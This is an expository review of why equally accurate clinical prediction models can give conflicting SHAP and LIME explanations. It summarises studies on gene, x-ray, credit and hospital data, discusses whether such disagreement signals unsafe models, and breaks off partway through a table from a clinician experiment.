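$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\,\ell-1} A_\ell + p^{\,d}, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{1}{d}$$

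where A_ℓ is the share in common among the first ℓ. For C and D these shares are 0, 1, 2/3 and 1. With p = 0.75 the result is 0.70, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Sign agreement is the fraction of the top k inputs that are in both lists and have the same sign:

$$\mathrm{SA}_k = \frac{|\{\,i \in T_k \cap T'_k : \operatorname{sign}\phi_i = \operatorname{sign}\phi'_i\,\}|}{k}$$

A change of sign is serious in medicine, because an input that raises the risk in one explanation lowers it in the other. However, this measure depends on both whether the signs match and whether the same inputs appear in both top-three lists. C and D score 2/3 even though all their signs match, because age and sodium each appear in only one of the lists.

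| Measure | C and D | C and E |
|---|---|---|
| Vector distance (0 = identical) | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Top-three overlap | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.70 | 1 |
| Sign agreement, top three | 0.67 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.6 | 1 |

D is much closer to C than E is in vector distance, but C and E agree perfectly on every other measure, while C and D do not. The leading input can change even when the distance is small, because the top two shares may be almost equal. If they differ by g, moving each by g/2 toward the other makes them tie, and any further movement swaps them. The distance at the tie is only g/√2, or 0.007 in model C. Conversely, the other measures can miss a large difference in shares. C and E rank the inputs identically, but creatinine accounts for 77% of the total in E and 38% in C, which a clinician might well consider a different explanation.

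Real data can produce the same conflict between measures. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained several types of model with different seeds and compared their overall SHAP rankings of 47 inputs. The linear model was the most stable by Spearman correlation over all the inputs, scoring 0.92, while the tree-based models scored between 0.76 and 0.79. But the tree-based models were the most stable when the measure was overlap among the five top-ranked inputs. Most of the 47 inputs hardly mattered, and their order in the tree-based models was largely noise.

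### Separating the model from the explainer

Hwang and colleagues designed an experiment to compare how much explanations vary when the model changes with how much they vary from explainer noise. The model seed controls training and model selection, and the explainer seed controls which background cases SHAP draws. The researchers first varied the model seed with the explainer's setting fixed, then varied the explainer seed while keeping the same trained model. Each set of five runs gave ten pairs of explanations for every test case.

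The study used four datasets. Of the two small ones, one had eight inputs for predicting diabetes in 392 patients, and the other covered 988 loan applicants in Germany. The other two datasets, on income and credit default, had about 45,000 people each. The models were decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two types of neural network.

On the small datasets, changing the model generally altered explanations more than changing the background sample, although some types of model were exceptions. On the large datasets, changing the background sample had the larger effect. This is probably because a wider range of models can fit a small dataset, which would be consistent with the greater variation in predictions among models trained on few patients. But these four datasets can't establish that size is the cause, because they also differ in subject and inputs.

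Explainer noise was still considerable. With the diabetes data and the neural network FT-Transformer, changing only the background sample altered the top three inputs in 30% of comparisons and the top input in 6%. With the credit default data, the figures were 49% and 43%.

To judge whether such differences are large, Hwang and colleagues compared them with random reference models. For rankings, they generated random variations of one order of the inputs, with bigger rearrangements less likely. For vector distance, they divided a fixed total at random among the inputs. They used the lowest average distance over a range of settings as the threshold for each measure. Many pairs of explanations exceeded the threshold for the top three inputs, but almost none did for vector distance.

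Hwang and colleagues call this an "illusion of stability", but the two thresholds are not equally strict. The Jaccard distance (1 minus the overlap) between two top-three lists can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, and the threshold was below 0.5, so replacing even one input exceeded it. The threshold for vector distance was much harder to reach. For eight inputs, their formula puts it at about 0.12, or 12 percentage points of risk. This partly explains why the two results differ.

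A larger background sample reduces the noise. On the credit default data, the top three features changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background cases and in 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, they never changed when all 313 training patients were used as the background. Summarising the training data as 100 typical cases also made explanations more repeatable, but it changed what they measured. For a decision tree on the credit default data, 89% of explanations using this summary had a different top three from the explanation based on the full training data, compared with 6% when the 100 cases were drawn at random.

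The experiment does not fully separate the two sources. SHAP may also sample which combinations of inputs to reveal, and the explainer seed did not reliably control that step. This mattered most for the German loan data, whose 16 inputs have 65,536 possible combinations. The software evaluated at most 1,024 of them. Even with the full training data as background, the neural networks' top three inputs changed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons under most sampling methods. For the diabetes data, the software could evaluate all 256 combinations.

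A more important gap for a validation study is that Hwang and colleagues did not require the retrained models they compared to pass a test of equal accuracy or to give the patient the same risk. Some of the explanation disagreement they attribute to the model may therefore occur where the models' predictions also differ.

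## How often do equally accurate clinical models give different explanations?

Researchers who compare equally accurate models usually find that at least some explanations differ. How often this happens depends on the data, the kinds of model and how disagreement is measured. The most direct study was of credit and insurance models, where the three main reasons for a person's risk differed between 36% and 84% of the time. Results from medical data range from near-complete agreement to almost none, but most medical studies do not compare explanations for individual patients.

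Many studies instead rank the inputs by their average importance across a population, which can hide disagreement about individuals. Suppose one model relies on creatinine in men and urea in women, and another does the reverse. If men and women are equally common and have similar test results, the two inputs are equally important on average in both models, but the models' explanations differ for nearly every patient.

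### Ten thousand cancer classifiers

Bensmail trained logistic regression models with a ridge penalty to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using the activity of 1,000 genes in samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. Bensmail split the patients into training and test sets in 100 different ways and fitted models with 100 penalty strengths for each split. Models from the same split had the same training patients, so only the penalty could make them differ.

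The models were about 98.4% accurate on average. Those with strong penalties were 0.21 percentage points more accurate than those with weak penalties, well within Bensmail's tolerance of one point. That tolerance is generous for models that make so few errors, since even 0.21 points is about an eighth of the average error rate. The gap also appeared in 96 of the 100 divisions. The two groups are therefore equally accurate by Bensmail's tolerance, but probably not by a strict statistical test.

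The models' explanations overlapped only partly. The lists of the 50 most important genes from the two extremes of the penalty range had about 34 genes in common, and the lists changed gradually between those extremes. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, but in none for the weakly penalised models. The gene CCK was in the top 50 for the strongly penalised models in only 2 divisions, and for the weakly penalised models in 87.

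Correlated genes are a plausible cause, as with creatinine and urea. When Bensmail compressed the gene data into uncorrelated components, the models no longer fell into groups with different explanations. But compression also discards information, so this test does not prove that correlation was the cause.

This study averages each explanation over 200 test patients who were hard for another model to classify. The average is more informative about individual patients when the model is linear, because changing a gene's coefficient multiplies its SHAP share by the same factor for every patient. The order of the genes can still differ between patients.

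Biomarker researchers often average explanations over several penalty strengths and publish the top genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each did this twice, once over a range centred on strong penalties and once over a range centred on weak ones. The average accuracy of the models differed by 0.06 points. When each researcher picked the top ten genes from each range for further study, the two lists shared 6.8 genes on average. When 25 genes shared by models across the whole penalty range were removed, the new top-ten lists shared only 2.4.

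Averaging can also produce an explanation that matches none of the models averaged. In a simulation with a more conventional range of penalties, 43 of 50 researchers reported a list that mixed genes typical of strong penalties with genes typical of weak ones more fully than any single model they had fitted.

### Agreement and apparent reversal on the same data

Bensmail also trained gradient-boosted trees on the same cancer data, changing only the random seed. The software sampled patients and genes at random during training, so each seed gave a different model, but the models' explanations were nearly the same. Bensmail compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two explanations divide the credit in the same proportions and −1 when every sign is reversed. The average for SHAP was 0.98, and no pair of models scored below 0.89 with either SHAP or LIME. The boosted trees also favoured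 most of the genes typical of strongly penalised logistic regression, including 13 of the 16 most reproducible ones.

Neural networks trained with different seeds also mostly agreed, with an average similarity of 0.86 under SHAP. But in 95 of the 100 divisions, at least one pair of networks gave broadly opposite explanations. The most extreme pair had a similarity of −0.96, so genes that counted towards a tumour in one network counted against it in the other. Typically only about 3 in 100 networks had reversed explanations, and these were about as accurate as the rest.

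This reversal may be an artefact of Bensmail applying SHAP to the tumour score alone. The network also calculates a score for normal tissue, and the predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose that higher activity of a gene raises the tumour score from 1 to 2 in one network and leaves the normal score at 0. In another network, it lowers the tumour score from 1 to 0 and the normal score from 0 to −2. The difference rises from 1 to 2 in both networks, so the probability of a tumour rises equally. But SHAP would give the gene opposite signs, because the tumour score rises in the first network and falls in the second. LIME, applied to the probability, found no separate group of reversed networks.

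### Refitting a published biomarker study

Agreement was lowest in Bensmail's reconstruction of a 2021 study by Lewis and Kemp, which predicted whether tumours would resist radiation. Bensmail refitted the model on 20 resamples of 915 tumour samples, with 22,835 genes as inputs. On average, two refits shared about nine of their top 50 genes.

Each refit was explained on its own test patients, so Bensmail checked whether differences between patients caused the disagreement. The top-50 lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.89 when one refit was explained on two separate groups of 40 patients, but 0.11 when two refits were explained on the same 40 patients. The disagreement therefore came mainly from the models.

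Averaging all 20 refits produced a list of 50 genes that did not describe any single refit well. The closest refit had 23 of these genes in its own top 50, and none of the genes was in the top 50 of every refit. The data had about 25 genes for every tumour sample, so very different sets of genes can probably make similar predictions.

These refits were not shown to be equally accurate. Their AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, although some of that spread is chance because each was tested on a different set of 183 samples. The result shows how much an explanation can depend on the training sample, but some of the disagreement may come from some refits being less accurate.

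### Chest x-rays

Watson, Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained a neural network that detects oedema, or excess fluid, on chest x-rays. They used 77,483 images, about half of which showed the condition, and changed only the random seed or the order of the training images. The networks were about 76% accurate, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

To compare two networks, Watson and colleagues trained a logistic regression to look at an explanation and identify which network it came from. If M is the share of correct identifications, their consistency score for the pair is

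$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

A score of 1 means the logistic regression did no better than guessing, and 0 means it was always right. The average score for SHAP was 0.33, which means the regression identified the correct network about 83% of the time. The average was 0.17 for integrated gradients, a method based on how the output responds to small changes in the image. The SHAP explanations differed in the lungs and heart and also in the background of the image.

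A low score does not necessarily mean that a clinician would see a different explanation. If one network consistently gave a patch of background a tiny positive share and the other gave it a tiny negative one, the logistic regression could tell their explanations apart perfectly. A high score can also occur when explanations differ greatly. Models A and B from the kidney example would score close to 1, even though they rank creatinine and urea in opposite orders for most patients. Each input's share averages zero across the population under both models, so the logistic regression has no average difference to learn.

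Watson and colleagues also compared neural networks with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on images of handwritten digits. The support vector machines scored 0.94, while the neural networks scored between 0 and 0.22, lower than the x-ray networks did. Support vector machines probably scored well because their training has a single best solution, which leaves little for the random seed to change. Because this comparison used digits, it does not show that a different kind of model would give consistent explanations of medical images.

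Watson and colleagues also tested whether standard measures of explanation quality could detect the problem. One measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input, and another how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Both were only weakly correlated with consistency, which would be expected if each explanation is faithful to its own network and the networks differ.

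### Rankings of clinical risk factors

Two studies of more conventional clinical data compared SHAP rankings across a whole population, and reached different conclusions.

*Machine Learning Approaches for Hospital Acquired Pressure Injuries* (Levy, Lima and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 methods of predicting which hospital patients would develop pressure injuries (bedsores), using data from 57,227 hospital stays, only 241 of which involved such an injury. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.91, comparable to those of the machine-learning methods. The researchers added up SHAP values across the test patients for logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, and found that the machine-learning models emphasised different predictors from logistic regression. They warn that such disagreements could confuse clinicians.

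The evidence that these models are equally accurate is limited, because the test set contained only about 48 pressure injuries. A real difference in AUC could easily go undetected with so few cases.

*Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* reports much more agreement. The researchers surveyed 1,600 adults and used 18 inputs to predict poor wellbeing, anxiety and insomnia. For each outcome, they compared SHAP rankings from LightGBM, XGBoost and a standard gradient boosting model. The rank correlations were between 0.84 and 0.95.

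Even models with these correlations can differ in their top predictors. For poor wellbeing, XGBoost and gradient boosting had a correlation of 0.87 but shared only one of their top three predictors, sleep hours. XGBoost's other two were family type and chronic illness, while gradient boosting's were occupation and working hours. The paper states that all three models had the same top predictor for every outcome, but its tables show this only for poor wellbeing. For insomnia, all three models had the same top three predictors in slightly different orders.

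The researchers call these models statistically near-equivalent, but LightGBM's AUC differed significantly from the other models' in five of six comparisons using DeLong's test. Five of the six differences were still within the 0.02 tolerance that Adu Bonsu used, and the largest was 0.026.

Two features of this study may have increased agreement. All three models are boosted trees, so they build predictions in similar ways. The outcomes were also unusually easy to predict, with AUCs of up to 0.99, partly because the same statistical patterns recurred across the sampled neighbourhoods. If noisy outcomes allow more models to be equally accurate, as Rudin argues, agreement may be lower for outcomes that are harder to predict.

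The contrast with pressure injuries also fits Thackshanaramana's finding that tree-based models agree more with one another than with logistic regression.

### Explanations of single people

Brunet and colleagues measured how the explanation of one person's prediction would change if an organisation replaced its model with another that performed similarly. They used three non-medical datasets, on missed credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and car insurance claims, and compared SHAP explanations for 1,000 people in each.

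They formed two sets of models for each dataset. In the first, 100 models had the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed. The second contained the best 36 of 1,224 models, which could also differ in type (logistic regression or one of two kinds of neural network), settings and training sample. Each candidate was ranked on its own validation sample, so an easy sample could have helped a weaker model qualify. The researchers therefore checked on separate data that none performed unusually badly.

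The table shows how often two models from the same set disagreed about a person's three most important inputs. Two top-three lists count as different if an input or its sign differs, but not if only the order does. A sign counts as reversed if an input in either model's top three raises the risk in one explanation and lowers it in the other.

| Disagreement about one person | Models compared | Credit card payments | Loan delinquency | Insurance claims |
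|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different top three | Random seed only | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| Different top three | Best 36 models | 79% | 60% | 77% |
| Reversed sign in a top three | Random seed only | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Reversed sign in a top three | Best 36 models | 37% | 11% | 13% |

These figures use a sample of the population as the SHAP background. With a single average applicant as the background instead, the top three differed between 48% and 84% of the time.

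Some differences in the top three are probably just swaps between inputs with almost equal shares. A reversed sign is harder to dismiss. It was uncommon when only the seed changed but much more common among the best 36 models.

Brunet and colleagues show mathematically that, in linear models, correlation between inputs makes such reversals more likely. The kidney example shows why. A model with log-odds of −2 + 1.4c − 0.2u gives the patient with c = u = 2 the same 60% risk as model A, and gives most other patients similar risks to model A. But in this model, higher urea lowers the predicted risk.

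The study also tested whether disagreement between predictions could warn that explanations disagree. For credit card payments and insurance claims, the two were almost unrelated. For loan delinquency, people whose predictions varied more tended to have less consistent explanations, but the relationship was weak to moderate. Checking the stability of a patient's predicted risk would therefore be an unreliable way to find unstable explanations.

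*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* adds evidence from single images of clothing and everyday objects. Agreement between explanations hardly changed as the tolerance for equal accuracy varied from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. If the same holds for medical images, requiring models to be closer in accuracy would not make their explanations agree.

### Why there is no overall rate

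To measure explanation disagreement directly, a study would need to use medical data, compare explanations of predictions for individual patients, show that the models are equally accurate, and separate cases where the predictions agree from cases where they do not. None of the studies above meets all four requirements.

| Study | Data | Explanations compared | Evidence of equal accuracy | Same prediction required? |
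|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensmail, penalty strength | Cancer genes | Averages over 200 patients | Within 1 percentage point | No |
| Watson and colleagues | Chest x-rays | Single images, with one score for the whole set | Similar accuracy, no formal test | No |
| Levy and colleagues | Hospital records | Whole population | Comparable AUCs, few cases | No |
| *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* | Health survey | Whole population | Small but mostly significant differences | No |
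| Brunet and colleagues | Credit and insurance | Single people | Same design, or best 3% by AUC | No |
| *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* | Letters, digits, waveforms and everyday images | Single inputs | Within 0.1 to 3 percentage points | Yes, same class |

Hwang and colleagues and Thackshanaramana both included medical data and compared explanations of single cases, but neither ensured that the models were equally accurate and gave the patient the same predicted risk.

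None of this evidence supports an estimate of the disagreement rate for approved devices. The researchers mostly used public datasets and models they had built themselves, which are not a representative sample of products on the market. To measure the rate for a particular device, someone would need the developer's training data and procedure to refit the model and compare explanations for the same patients.

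Even then, the result would depend on which alternative models are included. In Brunet and colleagues' credit card data, including other model types, settings and training samples raised the rate of reversed signs from 2.3% to 37%. Bensmail found three different patterns in one cancer dataset by changing the type of model and what varied between refits, and therefore makes no claim about how common the problem is. Bensmail also did not measure how often developers using ordinary model selection would choose a strongly or a weakly penalised model, which would determine how often the difference reaches a deployed system.

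## Is explanation disagreement evidence that a model is unsafe?

Explanation disagreement alone does not show that a model is unsafe. It does show that clinicians should not read either model's explanation as the cause of a patient's risk. It can also be a sign that the models will predict different risks for unusual patients. However, a dangerous model can still give the same explanations each time it is refitted. A separate complaint, more about fairness than safety, is that patients deserve reasons that do not depend on a random seed.

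### Two conflicting explanations cannot both be right

Models A and B both put the risk of the patient with high creatinine and high urea at about 60%. The simplest argument for concern about their explanations has four steps:

1. Model A's explanation attributes the high risk mainly to creatinine.
2. Model B's explanation attributes it mainly to urea.
3. The main reason for the risk cannot be both creatinine and urea.
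4. At least one explanation is therefore wrong, so at least one model is untrustworthy.

The argument fails if each explanation is a claim about its own model, because both explanations are then true. Two insurers can give different weights to a driver's age and still each describe their own formula correctly.

But clinicians usually want to know why this patient is likely to do badly and what might help, which are questions about causes rather than the formula. If the explanations are claims about the patient, they do conflict, and in this case both are wrong. High creatinine and high urea are mainly signs that the kidneys are failing. A drug that cleared creatinine from the blood but did nothing for the kidneys would lower model A's predicted risk from 60% to about 17%, and model B's from 60% to 50%. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) likewise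 say that explanation methods show how a model behaves, and reveal causes only if the model itself is causal.

Even if the explanations agreed, it would not be safe to read them as causal. Models trained on hospital records have learned that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Every accurate refit might give asthma a negative share. A doctor who concluded that asthma protects pneumonia patients, and sent one with asthma home, would endanger that patient.

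The defence that both explanations are true also depends on each one describing its model correctly, which an approximate method such as LIME does not guarantee.

Whether the conflict endangers anyone depends on how the hospital uses the explanations. If nurses use only the predicted risk to decide whom to check more often, the choice between A and B makes no difference to this patient. The conflict becomes dangerous if a doctor chooses a treatment based on which bar on the chart is longer.

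### Models that use different inputs will diverge on unusual patients

A stronger argument treats explanation disagreement as a warning about predictions:

1. If two models explain the same patient differently, they rely on different inputs, or on the same inputs to different degrees.
2. Such models make different predictions when inputs that usually rise and fall together come apart.
3. Hospitals will use the models on some patients like this, although the validation data may contain very few.
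4. At least one model will therefore give some patients the wrong risk, and validation may not reveal it.

Suppose a second patient has high creatinine but average urea, so c = 2 and u = 0. Model A gives log-odds of −2 + 2.0 + 0 = 0, a risk of 50%. Model B gives −2 + 0.4 + 0 = −1.6, a risk of about 17%. The table adds a third patient with the two values reversed.

| Patient | Risk under A | Risk under B | Shares under A | Shares under B |
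|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2, u = 2 | 60% | 60% | Creatinine 2.0, urea 0.4 | Creatinine 0.4, urea 2.0 |
| c = 2, u = 0 | 50% | 17% | Creatinine 2.0, urea 0 | Creatinine 0.4, urea 0 |
| c = 0, u = 2 | 17% | 50% | Creatinine 0, urea 0.4 | Creatinine 0, urea 2.0 |

For the patient with c = 2 and u = 0, both models give creatinine all the credit, yet their predictions are far apart. The warning is in the explanations of the patient with c = u = 2, for whom the predictions agree. In linear models, the difference between an input's shares under A and B is

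$$\phi_i^A - \phi_i^B = (\beta_i^A - \beta_i^B)(x_i - \mu_i)$$

The two models' shares for creatinine differ by (1.0 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.6. When urea is also 2, its shares differ by 1.6 in the opposite direction, so the predictions match. For the patient with c = 2 and average urea (u = 0), urea's shares are zero, so the models' log-odds differ by 1.6.

The predictions of 50% and 17% contradict each other, although the two explanations do not. Both predictions estimate how often patients with these values have the outcome, so at most one can be right. In a symmetric population, patients with high creatinine alone have the outcome as often as patients with high urea alone. Each model predicts a 50% risk for one of these groups and 17% for the other, so it must be wrong about at least one.

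A validation study could easily miss this error. If the two measurements are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, only about 1 in 55,000 patients with c = 2 have average or lower urea. At a hospital where the correlation was 0.5, about 1 in 8 would. Such differences between hospitals are plausible because creatinine and urea also depend on things other than the kidneys. For example, severe liver disease can lower urea, and muscle injury can raise creatinine.

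In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) found similar divergence in real models. They call a development procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Such models may behave very differently elsewhere.

One of their experiments closely resembles the kidney example. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so a risk model can use any one of a group in place of the others. The researchers built many linear models, each using a different selection of one variant per group. The models performed similarly on people from the population used to build them, but their performance varied more in another population, where the correlations between variants can differ.

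They also trained neural networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, changing only the random seed. The networks performed about equally well on ordinary test images, but their performance varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. In a third experiment, the models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from health records. The researchers altered signals that partly reflect hospital routine, such as the time of day when measurements were taken. This flipped some of the models' decisions, and which patients were affected depended on the random seed.

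These experiments support the claim that equally accurate models can diverge in new conditions. But D'Amour and colleagues measured that divergence in predictions and performance, so their results do not show that comparing explanations beforehand would have identified the unreliable models or the patients at risk.

The link between explanations and later failures depends partly on the explanation method. Under the observational version of SHAP, creatinine's shares in A and B differ by only 0.16 instead of 1.6 for the patient with c = u = 2, so an analyst might expect the models to diverge very little. The simple formula also fails where inputs interact, as they can in neural networks and tree-based models. Some differences between explanations are only noise from the explainer.

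Brunet and colleagues found a weak link between prediction disagreement and explanation disagreement, but they compared the two for the same person. In the kidney example, the models give different explanations for one patient and different predictions for another, so the finding does not refute the argument.

### Shortcuts

Some of the best-known failures in medical imaging involve shortcuts, patterns that predict the outcome in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with ink before removing them, so ink is more common in photographs of melanoma. A network can learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer and then flag harmless marked moles as melanoma.

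D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from underspecification. If the ink makes predictions more accurate on both the training and the test images, accurate refits will tend to use it. They may all fail on the same patients while their explanations agree in highlighting the ink. Explanation disagreement can reveal a shortcut only if some refits use it and others reach the same accuracy without it.

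Even then, the shortcut has to be visible in the explanation. Shortcuts are easier to spot with health records, where each input has a clear meaning. *Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026) describes a commercial sepsis model that relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. If the test order were a separate input with a large share of the attribution, a reviewer could see the problem on a bar chart.

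A heat map that highlights part of an image is harder to interpret. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* gives the example of a highlighted region that contains both a real sign of melanoma and a ruler or skin mark. The map shows where the important pixels are but not which of these features the network used. The paper also points out that a dermatologist who finds a real sign in that region will tend to assume the network used it.

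*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes two studies by Adebayo and colleagues that raise further doubts. One found that explanations can fail to reveal a model's reliance on spurious patterns. The other found that explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained networks. A method that responds mainly to the image, and hardly at all to the network, would give similar explanations for almost any two networks, so agreement between the explanations would not be evidence of safety.

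Explanation disagreement is most useful as a warning when the inputs have clear meanings, the explanation method accurately reflects how the model uses them, and the usual relationship between the disputed inputs may not hold in practice. Testing the model directly on patients for whom that relationship does not hold gives stronger evidence, because it shows whether the predictions are wrong.

### Clinicians owe patients a reason that does not depend on chance

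The other argument would apply even if every prediction were correct:

1. Clinicians owe patients a reason for decisions that seriously affect them.
2. An explanation that would have been different with another random seed is arbitrary.
3. An arbitrary explanation is not an adequate reason.
4. A clinician who offers only such an explanation has not given the patient what the patient is due.

One argument for the opening premise, made by Hackstadt, is that a clinician who cannot explain how a model reached its prediction cannot obtain fully informed consent to treatment based on it.

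One objection is that the alternative models don't affect patients. A hospital uses one fixed model, which applies the same formula to everyone, and the explanation correctly describes that formula. The choice of model involves chance, but so do many other things in medicine, including which doctor is on duty.

However, hospitals replace and retrain their models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* notes that disagreement between the old and new models can lead to inconsistent decisions about the same person over time. Using a single formula for everyone also doesn't justify the choice of formula. A hospital could toss a coin once to choose between A and B and then treat every patient consistently, but the coin toss would still be its only reason for using the one it chose.

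How much this matters depends on whether the predictions agree. For the patient with c = u = 2, the choice of model changes the explanation but not the decision. Under either model, the clinician can also give the reason that both kidney tests are high and patients with such results often do badly.

The complaint is much stronger if the hospital has one dialysis machine and two patients, one with high creatinine alone and the other with high urea alone. If the hospital gives priority to the patient with the higher predicted risk, the machine goes to the first patient under model A and to the second under model B. The patient who goes without could reasonably object that an equally accurate model would have reversed the decision. But this objection is about prediction disagreement, and it would be just as strong if the hospital displayed no explanations.

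Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) also use dialysis as an example in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They generally oppose requiring explanations for medical AI, but make an exception for allocating scarce resources. There they would use an inherently interpretable model, even if it is somewhat less accurate, so that everyone can see the rules in advance. This would let patients and doctors challenge the rules, but it would not settle which rules to choose, since models A and B are both simple enough to read directly.

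### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Another reply to the demand for reasons is that doctors often use treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without fully understanding why it helps. Doctors have also made mistakes by relying on theories about mechanisms. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, believing this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. On this view, carefully tested results are a better reason to trust a model than a plausible explanation, especially when knowledge of the causes is incomplete.

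Babic and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they trust it because a regulator approved it and other experts examined the evidence. Doctors could come to trust a model in the same way.

Cinà and colleagues reply that drugs are the wrong comparison. They point to x-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate because users need to understand enough to prevent certain failures. They add that not knowing how a treatment works is sometimes a problem researchers should try to solve, even if doctors accept it for now.

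The comparison also sets a higher standard than most models meet, because good results can replace an explanation only if someone has measured them. A drug trial measures whether patients do better with the drug than without it, while a validation study measures whether a model's predictions are accurate, which does not show that using the model helps anyone. Babic and colleagues themselves note that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI devices as substantially equivalent to an existing product, usually without a clinical trial.

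### The case against relying on explanations

Babic and colleagues give several reasons against making explanations a condition of approval. They mainly criticize explanations produced by a second, simpler algorithm that imitates a complex model's outputs. The imitation must be imperfect, since a perfect one could replace the original, so its explanation may not reflect how the original made the prediction. They call the result "ersatz understanding" because users may believe they understand the model when they do not.

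They also argue that such explanations can be unstable, since changing a few pixels in an image may produce a very different explanation that even experts cannot justify. This problem differs from explanation disagreement because it concerns one model and two similar images, but it would give a doctor similar reasons for doubt.

Babic and colleagues argue that an inaccurate explanation of a model could mislead an investigation into who is responsible for a mistake, particularly if the system has several opaque components. Supporters of explanations often argue that they help such investigations. Babic and colleagues add that requiring explanations could reduce accuracy, because developers might have to avoid complex models that are hard to approximate. They expect the loss to be small for predictions from a few items in a medical record, but potentially large for images and genetic data.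 For higher-risk devices, they would prefer regulators to put more weight on well-designed clinical trials that show how the device performs when its intended users operate it.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist, and two colleagues made a related argument in the same year. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can be useful for studying a model's behaviour across many cases, but not for judging a single prediction. A user often cannot tell whether an individual explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition. Hatherley and colleagues report that the group also argues that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that the output is correct. For example, Model A's bar chart for a patient would look the same whether or not the patient later deteriorated.

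Ghassemi and colleagues recommend basing trust on thorough validation in diverse populations. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi also recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

A more faithful explanation method would not solve the problem of explanation disagreement. SHAP describes models A and B exactly, so a clinician's understanding of either formula is not "ersatz". The explanations still conflict because the formulas differ.

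Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations by comparing them with those of human experts. People often give reasons that do not match the mental process behind their judgments, yet others find the reasons useful. An imperfect explanation can similarly help a clinician predict how a model's output will change when the inputs change. Hatherley and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations improved users' decisions, although the evidence on clinicians is mixed.

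This defence still holds when explanations disagree, but only for the model in use. A doctor who has studied model A's explanations can correctly expect its predicted risk to fall sharply when creatinine falls, but would be wrong to expect the same of model B. The comparison with human experts is also incomplete, because two doctors who reach the same conclusion for different reasons can discuss those reasons, while a hospital that buys one model usually never sees the other's explanation.

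Cinà and colleagues argue that we don't have to choose between explanations and rigorous testing. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation might show that a model is clinically implausible before a trial begins. They also think that explanations of individual predictions can help clinicians notice problems, particularly when the inputs are familiar measurements such as blood glucose. Users will sometimes misinterpret these explanations, just as researchers misuse p-values, and Cinà and colleagues see better training as the answer to both problems.

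The argument for early screening is stronger when many models are equally accurate, because if one relies on an implausible input, the developer may be able to choose another without losing accuracy. But a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a model is safe. A kidney specialist would probably accept either creatinine or urea as a sensible predictor, and would have no reason to suspect from one bar chart that the model might be badly wrong about a patient in whom only one of the two is high.

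Validation has limits too. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, a 2023 letter in *Nature Medicine*, objects to treating external validation as the final test of a model's safety and proposes repeated validation at each hospital that uses the model. Local validation could reveal that creatinine and urea are less closely correlated at one hospital than in the original data. The hospital would still need to record outcomes for enough patients with one high value and one normal one to find out whether A or B is wrong about them.

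## How do explanations affect clinicians' decisions?

Explanation disagreement can harm patients only if explanations change what clinicians do. In experiments, a model's predictions often change clinicians' decisions considerably. Adding explanations has little further effect on average and does not reliably help clinicians notice a wrong prediction. The effects vary widely between clinicians, however, and most of the experiments tested diagnosis. Conflicting explanations are more dangerous when a clinician uses them to choose a treatment, but researchers have hardly studied that use.

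### Biased predictions with and without heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran one of the larger experiments, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of each patient's acute respiratory failure, using a written case and a chest x-ray. According to MDedge, the clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model deliberately given a systematic bias. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes as heat maps showing which parts of the x-ray the model focused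 on.

The clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Prediction shown | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
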